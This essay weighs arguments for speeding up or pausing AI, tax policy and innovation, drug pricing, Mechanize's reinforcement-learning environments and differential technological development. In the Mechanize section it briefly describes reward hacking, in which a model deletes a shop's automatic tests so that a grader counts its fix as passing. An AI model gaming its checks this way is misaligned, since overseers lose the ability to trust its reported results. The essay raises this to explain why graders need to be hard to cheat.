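Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument works for people who value the far future, but Barnett's depends on setting most of it aside. A modest concern for future people is enough to undermine his second example. If AI would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths. A one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would offset those deaths if humanity's survival were worth 60 billion lives. Eight billion people are alive today, and at about 130 million births a year, the other 52 billion would be born within the next four centuries.

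For this argument to work, one only has to think that the children of the next 400 years matter as much as we do, or that those of the next 800 matter half as much. It does not depend on settling galaxies or predicting the next billion years. Barnett could reply that people who never exist lose nothing, which is a respectable position in philosophy but a different argument from saying that the future is unpredictable.

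The LessWrong discussion also included a long argument about whether ordinary people care about humanity's future. Doubters cited falling birth rates and voters who prefer cheap fuel to a stable climate, while others cited nuclear waste rules that protect people for hundreds of years. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible people equally. He is surely right, but people who spend most of their money on themselves can still be horrified by the idea that nobody will come after them.

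Another objection to haste is that a society can reverse a decision to delay AI, but not its own extinction. Waiting also gives people time to learn more before committing themselves. Barnett answers that the same reasoning would have led Britain to delay the Industrial Revolution, and that he can't think of a case in which such caution clearly turned out to be right. However, a gamble can turn out well and still have been unwise, and, as with Andreessen's solved problems, the examples can only come from societies that survived.

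Delay is also irreversible for the roughly 170,000 people who die each day, because AI that arrives later can't save them. This is a good reason to demand evidence that a pause would make AI safer. But deaths during a pause are not as great a loss as human extinction, because the survivors can still decide what to do next.

### Opposing a pause and going faster

Even if Barnett is right that governments shouldn't pause AI, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. Someone could think the present pace is about right, or already too fast, and still expect a legal pause to backfire.

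The difference also matters morally. If a man stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, most people would say he harmed the patient. A scientist who retires the year before she would have found a cure has harmed nobody, even though patients die in that case too. A government that forbids AI development is more like the gunman, while one that merely declines to subsidise it is more like the scientist. The government may still have a good reason to forbid AI development if it endangers everyone else.

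For someone who counts only consequences, the same break-even point applies to speeding AI up as to delaying it. Bringing AI forward by a year is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.75 of a percentage point to extinction risk, and this threshold is proportionally lower if AI would prevent only some deaths. But Barnett's claim that a pause would do little for safety doesn't show that a faster pace would do little harm. If people learn to make AI safe by using it and correcting its faults, they need time to notice the faults, and they would have fewer rounds of correction if AI passed through its awkward middle stage in two years rather than ten.

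More effort may also speed up AI less than accelerationists hope. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how the share of resources devoted to AI research affects the date of each milestone. If progress is proportional to the resources spent on it, and those resources are already growing at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, doubling the share brings any milestone forward by at most about seventeen months, and halving it causes a delay of no more than that. On the most optimistic view of AI's medical benefits, arriving seventeen months sooner would save about 85 million lives, roughly as many as a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk.

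## Cutting corporate taxes and regulation to speed innovation

Barnett wants one technology to arrive sooner, but other critics think effective altruists should want nearly all technologies sooner and should therefore support lower business taxes and lighter regulation. Inventors keep only a small part of the value they create, as Andreessen noted, and taxes and regulation make inventing even less worthwhile. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so an American invention also helps people in countries that paid nothing towards it. The argument might therefore appeal to someone who values everyone's welfare equally.

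Before the 2024 presidential election, Samuel Hammond, a Canadian economist who works on American policy, argued to effective altruists that cutting corporate taxes and regulation would speed innovation. This was part of his case for preferring Donald Trump to Kamala Harris. Hammond thinks utilitarianism is incomplete as a guide to personal life but roughly right for public policy, where one decision affects millions of people. He distinguishes two kinds of gains in economic efficiency. Allocative gains come from moving existing resources to better uses, for example by letting builders put up flats near good jobs. Innovative gains come from making new things possible, and he thinks they matter more in the long run because they compound. He expected Trump to be better for innovation, mainly through lower corporate taxes, tax relief for research and freer drug pricing.

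Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, argues that before governments subsidise inventors with grants or prizes, they should stop taxing the reward inventors already get. He doesn't want them to cut research grants to pay for lower taxes.

The long-run benefit of a policy depends largely on whether it raises the growth rate or raises income only once. If a policy permanently raised American growth from 2 to 2.1 per cent a year, people would be about 10 per cent richer after a century than they would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. They would be only 1 per cent richer after a century if it made the economy 1 per cent larger once without changing the growth rate. Extra patents could lead to either result, depending on whether ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Studies that measure income directly have mostly found one-off increases.

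### A century of state taxes and patents

Tabarrok relies on a study by Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021). *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* follows individual American inventors through patent records from 1920 onwards and matches them to personal and corporate tax rates in each state. Its main analysis covers 1.74 million inventors and 2.78 million patents between 1940 and 2000.

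A simple comparison of states would mislead, because factors other than taxes also attract inventors. California, for example, has high taxes and many inventors. The economists therefore compared each state with its own average and with the national average for the year. This could still mislead if governors raised taxes during a boom or cut them alongside other reforms that help business. So the economists also isolated the changes in each state's total tax burden that came from federal law, which no single state controls. Finally, they compared each state that made a large tax change with a weighted blend of similar states that did not.

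They mostly measured how inventors respond to the share of income they keep, rather than to the tax rate itself. For someone at the 90th percentile of income, the average marginal rate in the sample was 34 per cent, which leaves 66 cents of each extra dollar. Cutting that rate by one point raises the amount kept to 67 cents, an increase of about 1.5 per cent.

In the main results, a 1 per cent rise in the share of income kept after personal tax was associated with 1.8 per cent more patents in the state, and a 1 per cent rise in the share of profit kept after corporate tax with 2.8 per cent more. When the economists compared changes over ten to twenty years, which allows for slower shifts in a state's fortunes, the estimates fell to between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent for personal tax and between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent for corporate tax.

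Tabarrok was impressed that methods with different weaknesses gave nearly the same answer. The methods agree that higher taxes reduce patenting, but they agree less closely on the amount than it appears. Three or four years after a large tax increase, states had 12 to 15 per cent fewer patents than their comparison blends. Akcigit and colleagues divide this drop by the percentage change in the tax rate to get a response of about 2 for personal tax, in line with their other results. But their main results are based on the percentage change in the share of income kept after tax. A rise of 2.25 points in a 34 per cent rate changes the rate by 6.6 per cent but the share kept by only 3.4 per cent. On the same basis as the main results, the response would be between 3.5 and 4.4, about twice as large.

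### What an extra patent costs

Tabarrok also compared what the government pays for each additional patent through tax cuts and through research grants. The top tenth of earners pay $1.6 trillion in federal income tax, so he assumes a 1 per cent cut would cost $16 billion. He expects the cut to add 1.9 per cent, or 6,650 patents, to the roughly 350,000 the United States grants each year. That comes to $2.4 million per additional patent, which he gives as about $2.5 million. For grants, he cites research by the economist Pierre Azoulay, who found that an extra $10 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, led to 3.1 extra private-sector patents, or about $3.2 million each. Tax cuts therefore look slightly cheaper.

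This calculation uses "1 per cent" in two senses. Taking 1 per cent off people's tax bills lowers a 34 per cent rate to 33.66 per cent and raises the share they keep by only half a per cent. Akcigit and colleagues would predict a 1.9 per cent increase in patents from a full 1 per cent rise in the share kept, though at one point they themselves describe a 1 per cent fall in the tax rate as equivalent to such a rise. A one-point cut, from 34 to 33 per cent, would raise patenting by about 2.9 per cent, but it would cost far more than $16 billion.

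The extra cost depends on how much income the cut covers. If the top tenth paid 34 per cent on everything they earned, a one-point cut would cost a thirty-fourth of the $1.6 trillion in tax they pay, or $47 billion. Their average federal rate is nearer 21.5 per cent, so the same tax implies a larger income, and a one-point cut on all of it would cost about $74 billion.

Tabarrok's total of 350,000 patents also includes those of foreign inventors, who receive about half of all American patents and mostly don't pay American income tax. Leaving out their patents doubles the cost again.

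| | Tabarrok's version | One-point cut, if 34% applied to all income | One-point cut, at an average rate of 21.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cut | $16 billion | $47 billion | $74 billion |
| Extra patents, from a base of 350,000 | 6,650 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Cost per patent | $2.4 million | $4.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Cost per patent, American inventors only | $4.8 million | $9.3 million | $14.8 million |

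The true figure could be lower than the one in the last column, since a cut limited to the top brackets would cover less income and some people would earn or report more when rates fell. But grants are cheaper than tax cuts in every corrected version, which reverses Tabarrok's comparison. He could fairly reply that tax cuts also encourage work and investment, so the government gets more than patents for its money. NIH grants also pay for more than patents, including the research itself.

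### Whether the country gains or a neighbour loses

Tabarrok's calculation concerns personal income tax. The case for cutting corporate tax has a different weakness, because firms can move. Akcigit and colleagues found that when inventors who work for companies keep 1 per cent more after corporate tax, they produce about 0.5 per cent more patents, and the number of them living in the state rises by 1.25 per cent. The economists conclude that almost all of the state-level effect of corporate tax comes from innovation changing location, and they found a much smaller effect for federal corporate tax. Most of the effect of personal tax, by contrast, came from inventors producing less.

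An effective altruist should care whether a tax cut creates new research or only moves it from another state, though a governor may not. If a tax cut in Ohio brings in a team that would have made the same discovery in Michigan, humanity gains very little. There may be some gain, because inventors do better work near others in their field. Countries also compete for inventors. Earlier research that Akcigit and colleagues cite found that top inventors living abroad respond strongly to a country's top tax rate, while those born in that country hardly move in response to it.

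This suggests that corporate tax cuts are a poor way to speed up innovation, but a national study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Short-Term Tax Cuts, Long-Term Stimulus*, Cloyne, Martinez and colleagues (2022) looked only at changes in federal tax, so moves between states can't explain their results. Governments often cut taxes because the economy is weak, which makes it hard to tell what effect the cut had. The economists therefore used a record of what policymakers said at the time to select only tax changes made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They separated corporate from personal tax changes and followed the economy for ten years after each, using data from 1950 to 2019.

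Spending on research and development (R&D) rose soon after a corporate tax cut. Productivity and national income took three or four years to respond, but they stayed higher after the cut had expired. A four-year cut of 1 per cent in the average corporate tax rate raised productivity by 0.5 per cent after eight years. Personal tax cuts had no significant effect on productivity, R&D or national income beyond three years.

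The studies' findings conflict on both taxes. One group found a lasting effect of personal tax on invention and a small national effect of corporate tax, and the other found the reverse. Hammond cites research on the lasting gains from corporate cuts, and Tabarrok cites the state study. A reader of both essays might think the evidence favours cutting both taxes.

Cloyne and colleagues say their results fit the state study well. In the economic model they built to match their findings, the stock of knowledge responds to a permanent corporate tax cut with an elasticity of 1.7, inside the range estimated for the states. But if most of the state response is relocation, a national response of the same size is puzzling. They suggest that personal tax cuts did so little because the cuts in their sample were short-lived and scientists don't change their hours much. A permanent personal tax cut could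 do more.

Cutting the corporate rate by one point costs the US government very roughly $13 billion a year. Each extra American patent therefore costs about $13 million if company inventors respond as weakly as the individual records suggest, or about $3.4 million if the national model is right, which is almost the same as through the NIH. It is hard to be confident in the lower figure because there have been few suitable federal tax changes to study, though Cloyne and colleagues got similar results from several statistical methods.

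### Why a tax on profits would discourage research

Companies could already deduct research spending in full for most of the period, so it isn't obvious why the corporate tax rate should affect research at all. If a firm deducts its costs at the same rate as the government taxes its profits, the government in effect pays a share of the cost and takes the same share of the return, so a project that is worthwhile before tax is still worthwhile after it.

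Cloyne and colleagues think the answer is in the market for finished ideas. A firm that buys a patent must spread the deduction over fifteen years. Suppose it pays $100 for a patent that will bring in profits worth $110 today, and the tax rate is 21 per cent. With an immediate deduction, the patent costs $79 after tax and returns $87, so the firm buys it. If the firm has to spread the deduction over fifteen years, and discounts the future at 7 per cent a year, the tax it saves is worth only about $13 today. The patent then costs slightly more after tax than it returns, so the firm doesn't buy it. Inventors then get lower prices for their ideas and have less reason to produce them.

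They found some support for this in share prices. After a corporate tax cut, companies with many patents and other intangible assets rose in value relative to companies with few, and gradually increased their R&D over the following years.

If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for lower corporate tax rates. In the model, a permanent rate cut has no effect on national income or the price of ideas when firms can deduct all investment immediately. A government could therefore remove the obstacle to innovation by changing the deduction rules while still taxing profits.

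### What the 2017 tax cut did

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 was a much larger experiment. It cut the top federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent and let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) reviews the research on its effects.

Firms with larger tax cuts invested more, and total corporate investment in buildings and equipment rose by about 11 per cent in response. Hammond quotes a figure of about 20 per cent, but that is the short-run increase for a firm with an average-sized tax cut, compared with no reform, not an estimate for the whole economy.

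The law's effects on income were much smaller than its supporters had promised. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues expect it to raise national income by less than 1 per cent in the long run. They estimate that annual wages will rise by about $750 per worker, compared with the $4,000 to $9,000 that White House economists had predicted. Corporate tax revenue fell by 40 per cent, and the extra investment fell far short of offsetting the loss.

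They also found that some parts of the law produced more investment per dollar than others. A lower rate benefits a factory built in 2005 as much as one a company is considering now, even though it can't affect the decision to build the older one. Immediate deductions go only to new investment. Recommending business tax cuts in general is therefore too broad. Someone who cares about innovation should prefer generous deductions to low rates, as the patent example also suggests.

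### Whether tax cuts create star inventors

A few inventions matter far more than the rest, so a policy that produced many more minor inventors might do little good. In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to the tax returns of 1.2 million American inventors. The best-paid 1 per cent earned more than 22 per cent of all inventors' income. Inventors whose patents were in the top 1 per cent for citations by later patents earned on average over $1 million a year in their forties.

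The economists use these facts, and some assumptions about how people choose careers, to argue that lower top tax rates would add little to innovation. If talented people can tell in advance that they will be stars, they expect to earn so much that a slightly lower tax won't change their choice. The tax cut would bring in only people who were nearly indifferent about becoming inventors, and who would tend to make less important inventions.

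If nobody can tell in advance which inventors will succeed, an inventing career is like a lottery ticket. A tax cut might raise a successful inventor's after-tax payoff from $5 million to $6 million, but the sixth million adds little to their happiness, so the cut draws few more people into inventing. Many children also never consider inventing because they have never met an inventor. In related work, Bell and colleagues found that children who move to an inventive area when young are more likely to become inventors, and that girls' chances rise with exposure to female inventors but not male ones.

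They say they have no direct evidence for the prediction about taxes, which concerns only the choice of career. Taxes might still affect how hard inventors work, where they live or what their employers spend. Akcigit and colleagues found that highly cited patents also respond to taxes, and that the average quality of patents hardly changes. This is evidence against the idea that tax cuts attract only mediocre work, but their patent records omit people who decided against inventing.

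A shortage of inventors would weaken the case for grants as well as tax cuts. If the number of scientists is fixed, both may mainly raise their salaries. Mentoring children who would otherwise never think of inventing could be a better investment than either, though Bell and colleagues don't claim to know which programmes would work.

### Drug prices and drug approval

Hammond's main example of harmful regulation is drug pricing. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some medicines that have been on sale for several years. This works much like a tax on successful drugs. Companies spend heavily on candidates that fail and recover the money from the few that succeed, so they try fewer when they expect lower prices. Hammond cites an estimate by the economist Tomas Philipson that the law will lead to 135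 fewer new drugs by 2039. He also approves of Tyler Cowen's remark that supporters of price controls may be causing millions of early deaths.

The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to prevent about 13 drugs out of 1,300 over thirty years. Philipson expects ten times as many in a little over half the time. One reason to doubt the higher estimate is that the controls begin late in a drug's life. If a company discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a dollar of sales ten years after launch is worth 39 cents at launch. The number of deaths also depends on which drugs are never developed. A company will presumably drop its least profitable candidates first, and these could be near-copies of existing medicines or treatments for diseases of the poor. The controls will also let some patients take a medicine they couldn't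 previously afford.

Drug approval has a similar problem of invisible victims. If an official approves a dangerous drug, the harm is reported in the news, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Regulators are therefore probably too cautious, at least about treatments for people who are already dying. But the Food and Drug Administration usually decides within a year of receiving an application, whereas companies spend around ten years developing a drug before that, much of it on clinical trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, often because they don't work. Without the trials, patients would get good drugs years earlier, but they would also get a larger number of useless ones, and doctors would have little way to tell them apart.

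Running the trials faster is more promising. Hammond has a good example in Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop covid vaccines. He says it directly saved about 140,000 American lives by making vaccines available sooner. He traces it to a September 2019 report in which White House economists argued that producing a vaccine quickly mattered more than making it as effective as possible. He points out that no lobby had asked for such a policy, and that it came from the economists' own convictions.

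Operation Warp Speed is strong evidence that speed saves lives, but weaker evidence for small government. Officials ordered hundreds of millions of doses and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so taxpayers took on much of the companies' risk. Regulators still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The programme saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence, such as building production lines during the trials, and not by lowering taxes.

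Kidney policy is a smaller case where effective altruists and libertarians wanted the same thing. The first Trump administration let living donors recover more of their expenses and supported dialysis at home, after lobbying by Waitlist Zero, a group with ties to effective altruism. Hammond thinks the changes plausibly saved billions of dollars and tens of thousands of years of healthy life. He doesn't show the calculation, but no one was obviously worse off.

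### Hammond's predictions after the election

Hammond was recommending a government as well as a set of policies, and Trump's second term has tested some of what he expected.

Starting in 2022, companies had to spread deductions for domestic research costs over five years, a change that Hammond linked to layoffs at technology firms and about $15 billion a year in lost investment. He thought Republicans were more likely to fix this, though Trump's own 2017 law had introduced it. This proved right in July 2025, when Trump signed a budget law that permanently restored the immediate deduction for domestic research and for equipment. The law didn't change the fifteen-year rule for purchased patents, which Cloyne and colleagues blame for discouraging innovation. Hammond had also expected Trump to fight to extend the 21 per cent corporate rate, but that rate had no expiry date.

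His forecast on drug prices was inaccurate. He had criticised Harris for wanting to cap American prices at the average in other rich countries, and expected Trump to try to undo the existing controls. In May 2025 Trump instead ordered officials to seek prices matching the lowest paid in comparable countries, and several large companies then agreed to lower prices for some patients. Medicare also continued to negotiate prices. This was partly foreseeable, since Trump had tried in his first term to tie Medicare's prices to foreign ones.

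Hammond also noted that J. D. Vance supported a "substantial increase" in federal research spending, and hoped for a shake-up that would favour unconventional scientists. The administration shook up federal research without the spending increase. In 2025 it cancelled thousands of research grants and asked Congress to cut the NIH budget by about 40 per cent and the National Science Foundation's by more than half. Early in 2026 Congress instead gave the NIH slightly more than before and cut the foundation's budget by only a few per cent. The administration also ended about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology that Warp Speed had helped to prove, and imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, whom Hammond had expected Trump to welcome.

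Hammond made no prediction about foreign aid, probably his most serious omission for an audience of effective altruists. A commenter pointed this out at the time, arguing that PEPFAR, the AIDS programme George W. Bush started, was among the best reasons to favour Republican presidents, and that Trump had already reduced its funding. In 2025 the administration cancelled most of the US Agency for International Development's programmes and closed it as a separate body. PEPFAR survived in reduced form, and Congress later voted more for global health than the White House had requested. The disruption still harmed people who needed cheap medicines that already existed.

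This shows how much Hammond's case depended on guessing what one administration would do, though it doesn't show that research deductions are a bad idea or that Warp Speed failed. He had advised readers to give a candidate's personal character little weight except where it affected outcomes. Readers could have accepted his economics and still thought a president's temperament and choice of officials would matter more than his party's view of corporate tax.

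### What the patents and the money are worth

A reader of Tabarrok's essay objected that patents are a poor measure of welfare, because private firms patent advertising methods and kitchen gadgets, while patents from NIH research are more likely to concern vaccines or painkillers. Tabarrok had suggested that private firms choose research of more value to society than a grant committee does. The reader seems to be right about medicine, since a firm has little reason to study a disease whose sufferers can't pay. Tabarrok may well be right about consumer goods and industrial processes. Citation counts don't settle the disagreement, because a clever way of targeting advertisements can inspire many later patents.

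The lost revenue also has other uses. It goes to shareholders, most of whom are well off by world standards, and an effective altruist will think an extra dollar does far more for a poor person. On the GiveWell figures given earlier, its programmes save a life for very roughly $5,000, so 1 per cent of the $13 billion cost of a one-point corporate tax cut could save about 26,000 lives. Congress wouldn't have spent the money on mosquito nets, so the realistic alternative is ordinary federal spending or a smaller deficit, and tax cuts compare better with those. The comparison with GiveWell's programmes matters more to someone deciding which cause to campaign for. Neither Hammond nor Tabarrok tries to show that an hour spent lobbying for research deductions does more good than an hour spent defending PEPFAR, as they would need to.

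Policies that speed up innovation in general would probably speed up dangerous AI only slightly, though some people who fear AI worry about this effect. They are right that a tax break for research applies to AI companies as well as cancer laboratories. But if general tax relief raised AI research by 2 per cent, the formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* implies that any milestone would arrive at most about two weeks sooner, assuming that spending on AI research is growing at 50 per cent a year. AI companies that make losses also pay little corporate tax, so a lower rate helps them less than it helps established drug or software firms.

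## Paying for faster AI progress, in general or selectively

A tax break for all research barely speeds up AI, so someone who wants AI sooner might do better to fund it directly. Matthew Barnett made speeding up AI his job when he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to start Mechanize in April 2025.

### What Mechanize sells

At its launch, Mechanize said it would supply what AI systems need for "the full automation of the economy". It says on its website that it builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, which use them to train their models.

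Each simulated workplace contains an instruction, a working program and a grader. Suppose the instruction is to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout. The model tries many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the laboratory adjusts the model to behave more like the attempts that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026), one engineer takes about a week to build each task, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair and hard to cheat. For instance, if the grader only checked that the shop's automatic tests passed, the model might learn to delete the tests.

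Mechanize began with software because a computer can check whether code works. Its founders eventually want to cover everything people do at work, including long projects with no clear measure of success. They are betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour rather than from AI scientists. The blogger Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* quotes their estimate of the market, which is the total that workers are paid each year, about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

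Those figures measure what employers pay for labour, not the good that automation would do. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and an AI system does it for $5. The customer saves $95, but the translator loses $100. If she can earn $60 doing something else in the same time, together they are $55 better off. If AI can also do every other job, she may earn nothing.

The founders' best answer is that full automation would also greatly increase output. An economy that can build its workers isn't limited by its population, so the extra output could eventually be worth much more than today's wages. But most people now get their share of output by working. How much of the new wealth reached them would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did about it, which can't be predicted from the total paid in wages.

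### Whether a fixed course can be hurried

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that AI agents that can do a whole job will be so useful that somebody will build them. They therefore consider the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a false one. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

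The founders draw their evidence from the history of invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, who had no contact for about 10,000 years, both developed intensive farming, hierarchical states and monumental buildings. The founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and argue that people can delay the stream but not redirect it.

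If Mechanize's founders are right that a technology is certain to arrive, a company could still do good by making it arrive sooner. But the telephone is an awkward example for them. Gray was only hours behind Bell, so the telephone would have arrived almost as soon if Bell had given up. The more often several people invent the same thing at once, the less credit any one of them can take for speeding it up. The founders' argument works only if a small company can noticeably change when a technology is built, even though it can't change what people eventually build.

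Such a world is possible. But if a company can change the date of one technology, it can probably also change which of two technologies comes first, and the order can matter a great deal. The Aztecs may have been developing along the same path as the Spanish, and might eventually have invented guns. But when the two met, the Spanish already had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and they also brought smallpox.

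Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the founders' determinism and argues that people can steer technology by developing some kinds ahead of others. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic, believing that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. But Keller objects that the founders argue at length that full automation is coming and give no evidence that it will turn out well.

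This seems to me the weaker half of their case too, in the sense that determinism makes it harder to defend.

If production shapes politics, a society that no longer needs workers could be governed very differently. Rulers and employers have usually had to give people something in return for their labour, and full automation would remove that need. Zvi quotes Jan Kulveit's objection that the founders have no sensible answer to people gradually losing power this way.

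### What Mechanize had achieved by late 2026

Mechanize has done very well as a business. Early in 2026 it said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. The Next Web reports that by August the company had about 35 staff, and Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of them and license its technology. That figure covered the whole deal, including salaries and licence fees, and wasn't a price for the company. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could still sell to other laboratories.

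Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Google completed its deal with Mechanize. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue without its founding team. The final price is unclear.

It is much harder to tell whether Mechanize has made AI arrive sooner. Google's offer suggests Mechanize's environments are useful, but Google wanted them because its own models had fallen behind at coding. Helping a company that is behind catch up doesn't necessarily improve the best systems, though it may push the leaders to hurry. The engineers who moved had been making products for several laboratories and now work for one.

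Full automation is still some way off. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete entire online freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The success rate rose very quickly, from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, but the systems still fail about five projects in six. Mechanize has concentrated on software, so it probably contributed little to this progress.

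### What another dollar adds

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent from 2025. Much of this is for AI data centres. The total is about $2 billion a day, so the whole $1.5 billion Google deal would equal about 18 hours of this spending.

Suppose AI progress depends only on total spending, and a donor adds $100 million. The donation would bring advanced AI forward by about 72 minutes, during which roughly 8,500 people die. If AI prevented every death from the moment it arrived, the donor would save those lives for about $11,700 each. This cost per life is a year's spending divided by a year's deaths, so it doesn't depend on the size of the donation.

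Even on this most optimistic view of AI medicine, saving a life by paying for faster AI progress would cost more than twice as much as saving one through GiveWell's programmes, which costs roughly $5,000. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each life would cost $117,000. The cost would double if annual spending doubled before AI arrived, because the same donation would buy half as much time.

This calculation is rough because the four companies buy some things unrelated to AI, and other companies also spend a lot on AI. It also leaves out greater prosperity, which would count in the donor's favour, and any added risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh everything else.

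Still, the optimistic figure is close to GiveWell's. A donor who accepted it and found a use for money three times as good as the average would have a better case for funding AI than for funding bed nets. Mechanize's founders could argue, perhaps rightly, that training environments are such a use, since chips are of limited value if models can't learn to finish a job. But investors and Google were willing to pay for the environments, so a donor's money would mostly have replaced theirs.

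Public funding for research is easier to justify when companies can't charge for the results. The best example is probably the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that scientists worked out in the laboratory over decades, largely with public money. DeepMind used about 170,000 of those structures to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. No company would have had much reason to build that archive and give it away. By contrast, companies already compete to make general-purpose chatbots, so a government has less reason to pay for another one.

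Extra money may also do little to speed up AI if data centres are short of electricity, because a donor who buys more chips may only push up the price of chips. If a company has $10 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years and waits six months for a grid connection, the delay wastes about $1 billion of their useful life. An official who shortened the wait could speed up AI more than a large grant would, at little public cost. New power lines also serve homes and factories, so people who disagree about AI might still agree on building them.

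### Choosing what to speed up

Everything above treats AI as a single thing to speed up or slow down. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Much like Mechanize's founders, he conjectured in *Superintelligence* (2014) that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could give them. He concluded that we should think harder about the order in which technologies are developed.

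The idea doesn't always favour slower AI. Bostrom pointed out that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect us from other dangerous inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology, while nanotechnology wouldn't do much to protect us from superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, we face both risks, a total of 14.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, we face only 10 per cent. But if waiting gave safety researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 5 per cent, it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first.

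Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, proposed a more practical programme called d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He wants better air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses, early detection of epidemics and faster vaccines. In computing, he favours tools that protect privacy, mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and systems that help people judge what is true without relying on a censor.

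Buterin shares e/acc's fear of concentrated power, so he prefers defences that people can use without asking a central authority. Bostrom is more willing to consider strong government if the danger is great enough. But Buterin would go further than choosing which technologies to accelerate. In January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

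Nielsen (2024) treats the balance between power and safety as a recurring problem, in genetic engineering and geoengineering as well as AI. The comparison is helpful because we can more easily judge whether a technology is defensive in fields where we have more experience. A reasonable test is whether harm would rise or fall if everyone had the technology, including the people we would least like to have it.

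A technology's function doesn't always show whether it will make people safer. A missile shield, for example, might encourage a country to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. The developers' intentions are an even worse guide. Researchers motivated partly by safety helped develop a way of training AI on human feedback so that it would do what people wanted. The same method made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it set off a commercial race.

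### Three test cases

Vaccines pass the test fairly easily. They protect the people who take them, and often those nearby, and they make very poor weapons. The Soviet Union supplied a great deal of vaccine for the campaign to eradicate smallpox while also preparing the virus as a weapon, and the vaccine limited what that weapon could do. But some work done in the name of vaccines is not purely defensive, such as making a virus more contagious in order to prepare for it, which creates a more dangerous virus. A supporter of d/acc should fund faster vaccine manufacturing with few reservations and be much more careful about that kind of experiment.

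Software security depends more on timing. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool can find 95 of them. If the program's maker uses the tool first and repairs those flaws, an attacker with the same tool will find almost nothing, but an attacker who gets it first will have 95 ways in. In practice, the maker also needs time to send out repairs, and hospitals may run old equipment that is hard to update. Mathematical proofs of correctness are more reliably defensive, because a proof that a program can't be broken into is of little use to an attacker.

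General-purpose agents are the hardest case, and Mechanize's critics disagreed about whether its work was specialised or general. Zvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, as welcoming the company because he preferred specialised AI to a rush for superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. Ngo has the better argument, because an agent that can pursue long, vague projects and work around obstacles has skills that would be useful for almost anything, including AI research and crime.

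Zvi thinks the dispute depends largely on when superintelligence will arrive. When Mechanize launched, its founders didn't expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. If superintelligence is that far off, better office software could do decades of good before anyone faces the worst dangers, but if it is close, the same work may make it arrive sooner.

Some of Mechanize's work may make agents safer, however. A model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat more generally, so a grader that is hard to fool is useful to safety researchers as well as to customers. An environment could also penalize an agent for doing more than its user allowed.

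### AlphaFold and the case against narrow tools

In a discussion of Barnett's views, a reader suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down the language models that cause most of the worry. This is the most attractive form of selective acceleration, because AlphaFold has already helped many biologists and nobody considers it a takeover risk.

Barnett answered that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than digital agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Knowing a protein's shape helps with an early step in making a drug, but somebody still has to design the molecule, manufacture it, test it and get it to patients. More generally, he thinks the agents that people fear most are the ones that would do most to speed up technology, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

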